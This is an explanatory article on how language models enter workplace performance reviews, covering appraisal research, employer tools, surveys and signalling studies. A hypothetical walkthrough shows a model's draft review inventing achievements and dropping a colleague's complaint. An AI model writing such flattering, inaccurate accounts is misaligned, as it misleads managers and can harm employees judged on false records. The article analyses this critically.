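# Language Models in Workplace Performance Evaluation

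## How did employers judge performance before language models?

A performance review is an employer's periodic written judgement of an employee's work, often with a rating that affects pay, promotion or dismissal. Language models are AI systems trained on text, and they can write, summarise and grade text on instruction. Employees use them to write their own accounts of the year, managers use them to draft reviews, and some employers use them to summarise or score people's work. The effect of these uses depends on how good reviews were before. Psychologists have studied the quality of reviews for about a century, and most of their findings are discouraging.

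### The review cycle

A typical annual review might go as follows for a hypothetical claims analyst at an insurance company. In January, she and her manager agree on her goals for the year, which are to clear a backlog and train two new colleagues. In December, she writes a self-assessment describing what she did, and a few colleagues send comments. Her manager reads all this, adds what he remembers, drafts the review and proposes a rating, commonly on a five-point scale. Managers then compare and adjust ratings across teams in a meeting or procedure called calibration. A manager who has rated everyone "outstanding" may have to defend those ratings there to people who have never worked with the analyst. Finally, someone uses the rating to decide on a raise, a bonus or a promotion or, at the bottom of the scale, a warning or a dismissal.

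Evaluating performance takes managers about 210 hours a year and employees about 40, according to an estimate Elaine Pulakos cites in *Background to the Debate*, her introduction to a 2015 debate among industrial psychologists over whether to abolish ratings.

The ratings used in appraisals are not very reliable. Employees tend to rate themselves higher than their supervisors do, and the two groups also disagree about which employees perform well. The meta-analysis *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings*, which pooled 115 samples and 37,752 people, found a correlation of only .22 between self-ratings and supervisors' ratings (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one), or .34 after correction for measurement error. Peers agree with supervisors more closely, with an average correlation of .62 according to the National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991), a survey of the research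 on appraisal.

The manager has the hardest job. Colquitt, Murphy and Ollander-Krane, who argued for abolition in the debate, note that a manager must watch another person's work for a year, collect what others saw of it, weigh it all, and ignore whatever is irrelevant, including past judgements of the same person. Most managers do this with little or no training. Memory makes the job harder. Some of the research the National Research Council reviewed suggests that supervisors convert what they see into opinions about general traits, such as maturity or initiative, and remember those opinions. When they fill in a form about specific behaviour at the end of the year, they may be reconstructing that behaviour from the trait.

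### What a review is for

A performance review gives an employee feedback, determines her pay, and leaves a record that her employer can cite if it dismisses her and she sues. These purposes conflict. A manager has a reason to name her faults if he wants her to improve, but a reason to omit them if he wants to get her a raise. According to the National Research Council, most studies that compared ratings across purposes found that they were higher when pay or promotion depended on them than when they were used only for research or feedback, though a few found no difference. In one set of interviews in the US Navy, most raters said they thought about the consequences of a high or low rating before filling in the form. Researchers proposed separate systems for separate purposes as early as 1965, but employers have rarely built them.

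Courts have preferred ratings on specific, job-related qualities. But raters mostly form one overall impression, and their scores on the specific qualities add little to it. The ratings can therefore look much more precise than the judgement behind them.

A language model may well help with one of these purposes and harm another. Turning a manager's three blunt notes into a clear, courteous page may give the analyst better feedback. But if the page also includes details that nobody observed, it is a worse legal record than the original notes.

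### Validity, reliability and the common errors

Validity is the degree to which a rating reflects the performance the employer wants to measure. The National Research Council gives an example from the Second World War, when military psychologists selected bombardiers with a test whose scores predicted success in training. Several years into the war, concern about the hit rate on bombing runs led to a follow-up study, which found no correlation between the test scores and hitting the target.

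Reliability is the degree to which repeated ratings, or ratings by different raters, agree. If two supervisors who know the analyst's work give her a 2 and a 4, her rating depends heavily on which of them fills in the form. Colquitt and colleagues put the typical correlation between separate sets of raters in the .50s. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) pooled 132 samples and found a higher figure, .65, with .57 for managerial jobs and .68 for others. Agreement does not prove that ratings are valid, because two supervisors can share a prejudice.

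To test the validity of supervisors' ratings directly, a researcher needs an independent measure of the work, and few jobs have one. The National Research Council describes a search through more than 50 years of publications that found only 23 usable studies, covering 3,178 workers. The average correlation between supervisors' ratings and other indicators of performance was .27, with an uncertainty range from just below zero to .61. The correlation may be low partly because the indicators measured a different side of the job from the one supervisors rated.

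Psychologists have named the common errors in ratings. Leniency is the tendency to rate people higher than their performance warrants. For example, a manager might rate eight of ten people "exceeds expectations" in a year when the team missed its targets. Centrality is the tendency to cluster ratings near the middle of the scale, as when a manager who could easily name his best and worst employees gives both a 3. The halo effect is the tendency to let one impression of a person affect ratings of unrelated qualities, as when a manager rates an analyst higher for accuracy with figures because she speaks well in meetings.

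In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) plotted rating distributions that earlier studies had reported from firms with five-point scales. Managers in those firms hardly used the two lowest levels and put the largest group of employees in the middle or one step above it.

A lopsided distribution of ratings may still be accurate. Colquitt and colleagues point out that if one manager gives 4s and 5s and another gives 2s and 3s, the first may be lenient, the second may be severe, or the first may have the better team, and outside a laboratory there may be no way to tell which. The same doubt applies to halo, because people who plan well may really write well too. Training can reduce these "errors", but there is little evidence that the resulting ratings measure performance any better.

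### How much of a rating is about the rater

Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, tried to split ratings into their sources. They used two data sets, one of 2,350 managers and one of 2,142. The managers rated themselves on three aspects of performance, and two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager on the same three. With several raters per manager and several scores per rater, a statistical model can separate what the raters see in common from what only one of them sees. Suppose one boss scores a manager 5 on all three aspects while everyone else gives scores of about 3. The model treats the consensus as the manager's performance and the two extra points that recur in the boss's scores as that boss's own rating tendency, whatever its cause.

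This idiosyncratic part made up 62% of the variance (the spread in the scores) in one data set and 53% in the other. The managers' actual performance, general and specific together, made up 21% and 25%, and random error made up 11% and 18%. It mattered little whether the rater was a boss, a peer or a subordinate. The percentages describe differences across thousands of ratings, not the makeup of any one person's score. The ratings were used for the managers' development, with no stated link to pay.

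Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues (2020) dispute this division in *The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings*, warning that the statistical method in the 2000 study can mislead with data of this kind. They estimated all the components at once for 392 managers at a British manufacturer and 342 managers from other British firms. After they combined the separate questions into broader scores, the individual rater accounted for only 4–17% of the spread, the rater's role for 31–58%, and the manager's general performance for 27–39%. A boss and a subordinate see different sides of a manager, so a difference between roles may well be informative. The specific qualities on the form accounted for at most 3%, which is consistent with the psychologist Edward Thorndike's complaint in 1920 that raters could not tell a person's separate qualities apart.

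These lower figures say little that is reassuring about the ordinary review, in which one boss does the rating. Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues reanalysed the supervisors' ratings alone in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability* and found larger rater effects. At the manufacturer, these effects made up about 70% of the spread in supervisors' scores, and still 54% after averaging across supervisors.

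Some of the rater effect may reflect what each supervisor knows about the employee. One supervisor may have seen her with clients and another may have seen her run a warehouse, and she may be better at one than the other. Jackson and colleagues take a figure from assessment centres, where trained observers watch candidates in several exercises, and suppose that 34% to 38% of the rater effect could come from such knowledge. This is an approximation, because ordinary reviews do not record which situations each supervisor saw.

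The National Research Council concluded, mostly from evidence on non-managerial jobs, that ratings on well-chosen and clearly defined qualities can be "modestly valid". Colquitt and colleagues, reviewing nearly a century of research, call performance rating a failed experiment. A measure this weak can still help a manager notice that someone is struggling, but it is a poor basis for a bonus that depends on the difference between a 3 and a 4. Colquitt and colleagues cite a 2013 survey in which 89% of companies linked pay to ratings. The business magazine Raconteur reports a 2025 survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which 72% of workers and 61% of managers could not confidently say that they trusted their organisation's process.

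### Why supervisors shade their ratings

Supervisors see performance imperfectly, and they also have reasons to report something other than what they saw. Prendergast and Topel (1996) built an economic model of those reasons in *Favoritism in Organizations*. In the model, a supervisor privately and imperfectly observes an employee's performance, then reports a rating that raises or lowers the employee's pay. The supervisor cares about his own pay and, to some degree η, about the employee's, where η is positive if he likes the employee and negative if he dislikes them. If nothing restrained him, he would inflate a favourite's rating without limit. The firm therefore gathers its own information, such as output figures or a senior manager's impression, and cuts the supervisor's pay in proportion to the square of the gap between his rating and that information.

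Let τ be the amount that one point of rating adds to the employee's pay, and λ the severity of the penalty. Inflating the rating by b points is then worth ητb to the supervisor and costs him ½λb², and his best choice is

b = ητ / λ.

Bias in ratings increases with how much the rater likes the employee and how much money is at stake, and decreases as the penalty for bias increases. Doubling the bonus attached to each rating point also doubles the inflation in a favoured employee's rating.

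In this account, the supervisor cares about accuracy only because he fears a penalty if his report differs from the firm's information, which may itself be wrong. So he tries to guess what the firm knows. Since his own observation is noisy, his best guess lies between what he saw and what anyone would have expected of the employee. If half the variation in what he sees comes from real differences in talent and half from noise, he will report a performance ten points above expectation as five points above. To avoid the penalty, even a supervisor with no favourites therefore understates the best work and overstates the worst, which produces centrality.

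The model explains leniency less well. In it, supervisors dislike their employees as often as they like them, so inflated and deflated ratings cancel out on average. To match the generous ratings recorded in real firms, the model needs a further assumption, either that most supervisors wish their staff well or that they dread the quarrel after a low rating, a motive the National Research Council also describes. Experiments give the general framework some support. Rilke and Sliwka report that human raters behave on average much as it predicts, although individual raters make far larger errors than they would if they used their information rationally.

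A firm that acts on the model can make pay depend less on ratings, or it can rely on facts that a supervisor cannot distort, such as seniority, though seniority is a weak indicator of effort.

### Goodhart's law and the language model

Employers could also judge performance by countable results, but these are subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less informative once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. If an employer pays help desk staff by the number of tickets they close, that number will rise but become a worse measure of how many customers got help. The National Research Council found evidence of a similar distortion in appraisals. When employers add countable measures, concrete results crowd out slower work such as developing subordinates.

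A language model adds no new observations of the employee. It produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, based on its instructions, the material it is given and patterns in the very large body of writing on which its developers trained it. It can expand a manager's notes into paragraphs that read like a review. It can also condense a year of peer comments into a summary, which determines what the manager will read, or use a description and a scale to produce a numerical rating. Rilke and Sliwka gave a model little more than the names of chief executives and their companies and asked for ratings from 1 to 5. The ratings showed the leniency and centrality familiar from human ratings. If an analyst cleared her backlog in March and nobody wrote it down, the model's draft will leave it out or put something plausible in its place.

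## Where do language models enter a performance review, and how often?

The uses of language models in performance reviews, in rough order of how much judgement passes to the model, are polishing text, drafting from notes, collecting evidence from work systems, summarising colleagues' comments, proposing a rating, and ranking people for promotion or layoff. A manager who asks a model only to correct his grammar still makes every judgement about the employee, while one who asks it whom to lay off may make none. Most real uses fall between these extremes. The order is rough because much depends on who chooses the criteria. A model that lists everyone with five years' service and a current certificate is ranking people, yet it decides less than a model that reduces forty peer comments to three sentences.

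### Polishing and drafting

Polishing starts from a review that the manager has already written. Betsy Summers, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, described a careful version to HR Dive, a trade publication. The manager removes names and company details, pastes the text into the employer's own secure model, and asks it to assess the review for fairness, tone and effectiveness. Even polishing can shift some judgement from the manager to the model. If the model suggests replacing "misses deadlines" with "is developing her time management" and the manager accepts, the employee gets a different message.

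When a model drafts a review from notes, it also determines which points come first and how strongly they are worded. Axios' *Managers, employees turn to ChatGPT to write performance reviews* describes how several managers were already using ChatGPT this way in 2024. Stephen Lytle of Evara Health gave it his meeting notes, the employee's self-evaluation and feedback from others, and asked for an effective evaluation. Lee Gonzales, an engineering director at the coaching company BetterUp, took copious notes at one-on-one meetings all year and edited the resulting draft, because the models "make stuff up". A former manager at Dropbox had used ChatGPT for her reviews of staff and peers and for her self-review. If her colleagues did the same, one model may have written every document behind a single rating.

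Gonzales had a year of notes to work from. Summers thinks it is more common to give the model a basic prompt and let it act as an "ignorant ghost-writer", which produces text that sounds authoritative but lacks the examples an employee would need in order to change anything. She gave no figure for how common this is.

In late 2025, JPMorgan Chase began letting staff use its in-house language models to draft performance reviews. Finextra, citing the Financial Times, reports that the bank tells employees to treat the result as a "starting point" and holds them responsible for what they submit. The bank has more than 300,000 employees, and LLM Suite, its version of ChatGPT, gained 200,000 users in its first eight months. Carrier Management (2025), republishing a Bloomberg article, reports that managers may not use AI to assign performance scores or decide pay or promotion, and that the bank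 warns them the technology is "not a substitute for human judgment".

JPMorgan allows language models to help write a review but not to set the rating. This is a sensible distinction, but it is hard to maintain because the text can influence the rating. A manager who has just read three paragraphs of fluent praise will probably not give a low rating.

Drafting reviews with a language model is attractive because it saves time. Boston Consulting Group claims it cuts writing time by up to 40%, according to Raconteur. That figure is the best case, and the firm sells advice on adopting AI. Writing is also only part of the time managers spend on evaluation.

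### Collecting evidence and summarising it

A manager who drafts from his own notes still decides what counts as evidence. Citi, another large US bank, has given software some of the work of choosing that evidence. From June 2025, employees with access to the bank's AI tools could use them to draft self-evaluations, and in October the bank launched Citi Performance Assist for managers. Patricia Gould, Citi's head of total rewards, told HR Dive that managers used to search different systems and files for information. The tool gathers it automatically and writes a first draft, which the manager reviews, adjusts and finalises. Citi's chief executive, Jane Fraser, told a conference in Riyadh that she thought she "heard the cheer around our firm globally" at the news, as reported in Financial Planning's *Citi looks to AI to help bosses write performance reviews*.

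Citi employees can opt out of having AI used in their manager's review of them, and fewer than 1% have done so. Gould takes this to suggest that they are comfortable with it. The rate may also be low because most people leave most default settings alone, and because few would want to object just before their manager rates them.

Meta has a similar tool for the employee's side of the review. Its internal chatbot, Metamate, scans documents to summarise a person's achievements and feedback, though SiliconIndia (2025) reports that it handles context poorly.

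The case for summarising is strongest where there is too much to read. Benjamin Levick, who leads AI and operations at the corporate card company Ramp, uses AI to condense peer feedback and the work employees submitted during the year, and says the opinions in the review remain his. He told Bloomberg he would feel bad if an AI graded him and his manager merely read the result, but also if a manager with a few hours to spare read 2% of the material and judged him on that. His criticism of the old method is fair, because a manager who reads 2% of the record discards far more than a summary does, though the manager at least knows he has skipped something.

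Summaries may matter more in calibration meetings, where the employee's own manager may be the only person who knows her work well enough to notice an omission. According to SHRM, the US association of human resources professionals, the consultancy Accenture planned a tool that would combine feedback, recognition and performance against objectives into one summary for these meetings.

### One review, step by step

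Citi has outlined its system, in which software collects the material, a model drafts the review and the manager edits it. To follow the information in more detail, suppose the hypothetical insurance company buys a similar tool. The company's claims analyst has spent the year clearing a backlog and training two new colleagues.

Some information about the employee's work is already lost before any model runs. The claims system records the 640 files she closed, and her calendar shows some of the training sessions. Neither records the afternoon she spent talking a furious client out of a lawsuit.

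Next, the software collects the records it can reach. IMD, a business school, lists the usual sources as managers' notes, peer comments and numbers such as sales, customer ratings and completed tasks. The software misses anything in a system it isn't connected to. If the collected material is too long, the software has to select from it or condense it before the model starts on the review. This step can also introduce errors. For example, if a colleague handled a difficult file for months and the analyst closed it while he was on holiday, the file counts as hers.

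The software then combines this material with the employer's instructions to form the prompt. The employer might ask for 300 words on results, teamwork and initiative, in an encouraging tone. The material may not cover every topic requested. Nobody has written about the analyst's initiative, for example, but the model still has to produce a paragraph on it.

The model now writes the draft of the review. Three colleagues praised an employee's patience with the trainees, and a fourth wrote that she stopped answering their questions in November. The draft summarizes these comments as "colleagues value her support" and omits the complaint. It also credits her with "proactively" clearing the backlog and "significantly improving client satisfaction", although her manager told her to clear the backlog and nobody measured client satisfaction.

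Then the manager edits the draft. He remembers the furious client and adds a sentence about her. He deletes the false claim about client satisfaction, if he notices it. He can catch that error by reading the draft, but to restore the fourth colleague's missing complaint, he would have to go back to the comments that the tool was supposed to save him from reading. He chooses a rating and submits the review.

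Finally, the HR system stores the text and the rating under the manager's name. Unless the company also keeps the prompt, the sources and the first draft, a later reader can't tell which sentences are based on something the manager saw. In this review, the sentence about the client is, but the paragraph on initiative has no evidence behind it. Next year the software may well collect this review as evidence, along with a self-assessment that the analyst wrote using a model herself.

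### Proposing a rating

Talent Signal, a product from the payroll and HR software company Rippling, judges the work itself. It launched in September 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Rippling Rolls Out AI-Powered Employee Evaluation Tool*. Rippling's announcement, *Meet Talent Signal*, explains that the software processes a new employee's first 90 days of work. This means source code for engineers, and emails and chats with customers for support agents. Rippling planned to add sales staff soon after, using transcripts of their calls. Each employee gets one of three labels: "high potential", "typical" or "pay attention". With the first and the last, the manager also receives a detailed report with links to examples of the work. The manager can agree or disagree with a thumbs up or down.

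Josh Bersin (2024), an HR industry analyst, describes in more detail how the software chooses a label. It applies a general rubric that Rippling developed from client data, along with any values the employer adds, such as collaboration. It also identifies behaviour that high performers share and rates other employees on it. If all the top salespeople are highly inquisitive, for example, the software rates the rest on how inquisitive they are. Inquisitiveness might be a real sales skill, but it might equally be a habit that the best salespeople happen to share, and then someone who sells well in a different way would get a worse label than her sales deserve. Bersin also says the software ranks employees within a team, which Rippling's announcement does not mention.

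Rippling argues that judging employees from their work product alone is a useful check on a single manager's opinion, and that it helps those whose managers are too quiet to argue for them in calibration. This is partly persuasive, because a rating can depend heavily on who gives it. But many jobs include a good deal of work that never appears in a code repository or a customer chat. If an engineer spends a week repairing a colleague's design, the evidence may appear under the colleague's name.

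Rippling trained the first version on data from its own workforce and from customers who volunteered, thousands of employees in all. It calls the results "promising" but gives no figure for how well a label at 90 days predicts later performance. Nora Jenkins Townson, whose firm acts as an outside HR department for technology companies, told Bloomberg that start-ups often pitch her products, claiming to have fixed performance reviews. She thinks these products work well only if the employer has already defined success for each job. An employer that hasn't done this will be using the software's definition.

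### Ranking people for promotion or dismissal

By 2023, IBM was using AI to work out who qualified for a raise or promotion. *IBM’s HR team saved 12,000 hours in 18 months* (Williams, 2023) describes a system that reviews past performance ratings, skills, completed training and length of employment, then sends recommendations for managers to check. A manager who asks why an employee is missing from the list may learn that the employee lacks a certificate, and when the next exams take place. In an undated remark in CEOInterviews' *Nickle Lamoreaux on promotions*, Nickle LaMoreaux, IBM's head of HR, also described an AI agent that drafts emails to 30,000 managers, telling each which team members are eligible. According to HR Grapevine (2025), LaMoreaux said that AI systems now also write performance reviews at IBM and coach managers through performance decisions.

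A certificate is a good criterion to leave to software, because anyone can look it up and an employee can easily dispute a mistake. Checking one hardly requires a language model, which IBM's system may use only for the emails and the explanations. Past ratings are more troublesome, because if they depend as much on the individual rater as Scullen and colleagues estimated, the system passes one boss's harsh ratings on to the next boss, who sees them as facts about the employee.

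Ranking employees can take a single prompt. According to a customer story on Rippling's website, a user of its software typed one before a promotion round at Ignite Reading, asking for full-time salaried employees whose ratings were in the top quarter but whose pay was in the bottom half for their role and tenure. The purpose was to find good people whom the company might otherwise overlook. She set the criteria, and the software found the employees who met them. If she had typed "who deserves a promotion?", the model would have had to choose the criteria as well.

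### The US federal emails of February 2025

The most widely reported case is a plan that its supposed author denied. On Saturday 22 February 2025, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's HR agency, emailed federal workers and asked them to reply by midnight on Monday with about five bullet points on what they had accomplished in the past week. Elon Musk, whose Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had the task of shrinking the federal workforce, had announced on X that he would treat silence as a resignation, though the email did not mention this.

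On the Monday, NBC News reported that the replies would go into a language model, which would determine whether each person's work was "mission-critical". The report, also published by NBC Bay Area as *DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers*, cited three unnamed sources with knowledge of the system. They said the email had told workers not to send links or attachments because of this plan. NBC asked OPM whether humans would review the replies and got no immediate answer. The White House declined to comment. Musk replied on X, "No LLM [large language model] needed here", according to The Daily Beast. He described the email as a trivial test that anyone could pass by typing some words and pressing send. House Speaker Mike Johnson praised algorithms that Musk had set "constantly crawling through the data" at the agencies. Johnson did not mention the emails in that remark,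 though NBC thought it seemed to confirm its report.

OPM told agencies that replies were voluntary and that silence did not count as resignation. The State and Defense Departments were among those that told staff not to respond, while the Transportation Department told its staff to reply. A second round of emails followed about a week later, according to Fortune (2025). In a letter from the Office of Rep. Beyer, members of Congress later objected to the use of AI on the replies, but they too called that use only "reported".

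The evidence is better for a different set of emails, the replies to the government's January offer of deferred resignation, which it sent to federal workers with the subject line "Fork in the Road". WIRED saw materials showing that DOGE affiliates at OPM tested and used Meta's language model Llama 2 to review and classify those replies, as quoted in beSpacific's *DOGE Used a Meta AI Model to Review Emails From Federal Workers*. Sorting replies to a resignation offer is much easier than deciding whether someone's job is necessary.

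A model would have had very little information for the harder task. The email told employees to leave out classified information, so someone who did mostly classified work might have had almost nothing to list. Managers at the Environmental Protection Agency sent their staff sample replies. Other workers didn't reply because their agencies had told them not to. A model that saw only the replies could not have distinguished the effects of these circumstances from the importance of the job.

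### How common are these uses?

Survey results differ widely, mostly because the surveys cover different people and different questions. In 2025, Resume Builder, a company that offers tools for writing résumés, surveyed 1,342 full-time US managers online. Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* reports that 65% of them used AI at work, and that 94% of those users turned to it "to make decisions about the people who report to them", which is about 61% of the sample. More than half of these managers had used AI to assess whether someone should get a promotion or a raise, or be laid off or fired. A fifth said that they let AI make decisions without human input.

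The wording could cover very different uses. Axios points out that these managers might have been organising data for performance reviews, or they might have asked ChatGPT whom to lay off next. A manager who used a chatbot to tidy a year of notes before deciding on a promotion could truthfully have given the same answer as one who asked it whom to promote.

Headway, another company, asked 1,000 managers a narrower question and found that 33% had used AI to write feedback or prepare a performance review, according to TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review*, published in October 2026. In a similar survey a year earlier, 41% had used AI to draft or revise a review. The apparent fall may be due to different wording or respondents, and it would be odd if managers had given up the practice while the models improved.

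Employees suspect more use than managers admit to. Kickresume, which sells an AI-based résumé tool, surveyed 1,365 people from its customer database in November 2025 and reported that 72% suspected their managers of using AI to write their reviews. That total includes the 24% who answered "maybe." Only 18% were "pretty sure" that AI had written or heavily edited the review. The survey measures employees' impressions of their reviews, and a manager may write a generic review without AI.

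The only figures on the share of managers who write reviews with a chatbot seem to come from company polls of this kind. Independent surveys cover broader categories. For *The State of AI in HR 2026*, SHRM surveyed HR professionals in December 2025 (the report gives the sample as both 1,908 and 1,722) and found that 39% worked in organisations that had adopted AI in HR. Recruiting was the most common area, at 27%. Performance management was not among the top four areas, and the fourth was at 14%, so official use in reviews is probably no higher than 14%. AI use in performance management was more common in small and midsize organisations than in the very largest, although the largest were more likely to use AI in HR overall.

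SHRM's respondents could report only the AI tools their organisations had adopted, but managers do much of their drafting with other tools. In Resume Builder's survey, a little over half of the managers who used AI in personnel matters used ChatGPT, and only a third had any formal training. Use of tools that organisations hadn't adopted could explain much of the gap between SHRM's figures and Headway's 33%.

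*Algorithmic management in the workplace* (OECD, 2025) reports a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. About 90% of US managers said their firms had software for evaluating workers, compared with an average of 35% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 11% in Japan. But the OECD counted any software that sets targets, rewards good performance, penalises poor performance or maintains a leaderboard, and none of these needs a language model.

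The European totals depend just as much on definitions. When the OECD included software that gives workers instructions or monitors them, adoption in the four European countries rose to 79%. A study for the European Commission covered a narrower category, the use of algorithms or AI to automate decisions that managers traditionally make, and found it in a quarter of Europe's workplaces, Desmarais (2025) reports for Euronews. Employers also seem more cautious about penalties than rewards. Across the OECD's six countries, 23% of managers said their firms had software for rewarding good performance, and 14% said their firms had software for penalising poor performance.

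## What can a review tell its reader when a model wrote it?

A self-assessment gives a manager facts he has forgotten or never knew, such as what the claims analyst taught her two trainees. It also gives him a sample of how she thinks. If she explains clearly why the backlog built up and which of her remedies worked, he may infer that she understood the problem while she was solving it. Economists call such a self-assessment a signal, meaning something a reader can observe and use to infer something he can't, in this case good work. A language model that knows only what the analyst types in can't add facts about her year, but it can write a well-argued self-assessment for anyone, whether or not their work was good.

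### Why effort made a self-assessment informative

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how signals work, using education as his example. A degree can tell an employer something about an applicant even if the courses were useless, as long as able people find it easier to get one. A self-assessment can work the same way. An analyst who cleared a backlog has plenty to describe and can do it in an hour. A colleague who did little would need a whole evening to make his year look productive, and he will often give up and hand in something vague. The self-assessment is informative because writing a good one takes the colleague more effort than the analyst, and if it took everyone the same effort, it would mainly show who wanted a raise most.

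Suppose a department has 100 strong employees and 100 weak ones, and a reader knows nothing else about them. Strong employees write a convincing self-assessment 70% of the time and weak ones 30% of the time. The department then produces 100 convincing self-assessments, 70 of them from strong employees, so reading one raises the reader's estimate that its writer is strong from 50% to 70%. In general, if p is the estimate beforehand, and s and w are the shares of strong and weak employees who write convincingly, then

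P(strong, given a convincing text) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)w).

Now suppose almost everyone uses a language model, and the share who write convincing self-assessments rises to 90% among strong employees and 85% among the others. Of the 175 convincing self-assessments, 90 come from strong employees, so reading one raises the estimated chance that its writer is strong from 50% to about 51%. Self-assessments are better on average than before, but the reader learns almost nothing from a convincing one. An unconvincing one still counts against its writer, since only 10 of the remaining 25 come from strong employees, but some of those 25 people may have refused to use the model.

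This matters less to a reader who has other evidence. A manager who was already 80% sure that the analyst is strong would once have become 90% sure after reading a convincing self-assessment, and now becomes 81% sure. That loss is tolerable for him, but the other people in a calibration meeting, who have never worked with her, may have little evidence except the text.

The result depends on whom the model helps most. Suppose strong employees gave it better material, so that 95% of them wrote convincingly while weak employees stayed at 30%. A reader who initially thought an employee was equally likely to be strong or weak would, after reading a convincing text, raise the chance that the employee is strong to 76%, a larger shift than before.

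### Evidence from job applications

Researchers have tested the signalling argument on job applications, where the reader and the applicant are strangers. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off tasks and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024, a period that includes ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They had a language model grade proposals on nine questions, such as whether the writer understood the task and avoided boilerplate. The five questions about tailoring to the job counted double.

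Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher (a typical-sized difference) helped an applicant as much as cutting her price by about $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value a high score, because freelancers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored proposals and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. On average, freelancers spent only about a minute and a half on an application.

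By 2024 the average score had risen from 5.2 to 7.5 out of 18, and proposals written with the platform's own AI tool averaged 11.9. The value of a better proposal had fallen to about $15. Among users of the tool, those who spent more time had lower scores. Among freelancers who got the job, the score no longer predicted finishing it with a five-star rating, but time spent still did, almost as strongly as before. Diligent freelancers were still better, but employers could no longer identify them by reading proposals, even though scores varied more than before.

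Galdin and Silbert then estimated a model of the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated what would happen if written proposals carried no information. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Even in this extreme case, total gains from trade fell by only about 1%. Employers came out about even because they hired less able workers but paid less.

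Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the April 2023 launch of the platform's AI tool, which only members on certain paid plans could use. After the launch, the correlation between how closely a letter was tailored and whether it got a callback (a private message from the employer) fell by 52%. Freelancers who had tailored their letters least gained most from the tool, which is the pattern that would turn 70% and 30% into 90% and 85%. The correlation also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which letters had been written with it. An analyst who writes her whole self-assessment herself may therefore get no credit for doing so.

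Employers turned instead to the platform's reputation score, which became a 22% stronger predictor of callbacks. The equivalent in an insurance company would be last year's rating, which may reflect the boss who gave it as much as the analyst's work. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs in the five months after the launch, so the change doesn't seem to have harmed the market, at least at first.

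A manager who has watched an employee work for a year knows more about that person's ability than these employers knew about their applicants'. In Galdin and Silbert's data, over 99.9% of applications came from people who had never worked for the employer, and what the employer could see about them, such as reputation, explained only about 3% of the estimated variation in ability. The freelance results therefore probably overstate how much information a manager loses when a model writes the review, and are probably closer to what a promotion committee loses.

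### When help with writing removes noise

In many jobs, writing skill has little to do with the work. An excellent claims analyst who writes awkward English may well be one of the 30 strong employees in the example whose self-assessments failed to convince. If a model corrects her English, it also keeps the reader from mistaking awkward writing for poor work.

van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, call this the "clarity view", in which good writing helps a reader find the facts, and contrast it with the "signaling view", in which the writing is itself evidence of ability. They tested the two in an online labour market in the summer of 2021. Of 480,948 new jobseekers, a random half got software that underlined errors in their profiles, which serve as résumés, and suggested clearer wording. Employers were 8% likelier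 to hire the jobseekers in that half, with an uncertainty range of 3% to 13%.

In private ratings at the end of the job, employers gave an average of 8.84 out of 10 to workers who had the software and 8.835 to those who did not. If the software had tricked employers into hiring weaker people, the first average should have been lower. The researchers calculate that they would probably have detected a decline of 0.2 standard deviations in the quality of the extra hires, but they could have missed a smaller one.

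The journal abstract of *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* calls this help "nongenerative". The software could fix a jobseeker's sentences about her experience but could not write them for her.

That difference explains much of the conflict between the two sets of results. Galdin and Silbert also found that before ChatGPT, employers placed a high value on proposals tailored to the job. Correct English, a professional tone, and a mention of relevant skills and experience, taken together, had no clear effect. If employers learned little from polish, they lose little information when a model adds it. The danger is that a model will supply the substance too. A model that tidies the analyst's own explanation of the backlog probably does no harm, but one that expands "cleared the backlog" into three thoughtful paragraphs on its causes supplies the thinking that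 her manager hoped to see from her.

A model can also add information to a review by generating questions for the employee. If she writes "I helped train new staff", the questions might cover whom she trained, what they can now do alone and who could confirm it. Suppose 80% of strong employees and 40% of weak ones can name a result that the manager can check. A reader who thought an employee equally likely to be strong or weak would, after reading about such a result, put the chance that she is strong at 67%. This would hold even if writing took no effort, because fewer weak employees have such a result to name. Somebody has to check the result, since both models and people can invent one. Outright invention may be fairly rare. In Kickresume's survey, 3% of respondents admitted to exaggerating achievements in self-reviews, while 38% said they were mostly honest but made themselves look a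 little better.

The nearest test of a model in this role comes from scientific peer review, in which researchers judge each other's papers. At the 2025 meeting of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, researchers had a language model comment on more than 20,000 reviews and sent the comments to a random selection of the reviewers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and judges who did not know which version was which found them more informative. Most reviewers changed nothing, so an employer who tried this should expect many employees to ignore the comments.

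### Do managers write more feedback?

Employees would usually write a self-assessment without a model's help, but a manager without a model's draft often writes a single line or nothing. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on this second situation, with 11 teaching assistants in a university machine-learning course. The teaching assistants had to grade written homework, but comments were optional and had historically been rare. For a random half of the 2,828 answers, a browser extension offered a draft comment after the teaching assistant had graded the answer. A language model had written the draft from the question, official solution, grading rubric and student's answer. The teaching assistant could send the draft, edit it or ignore it.

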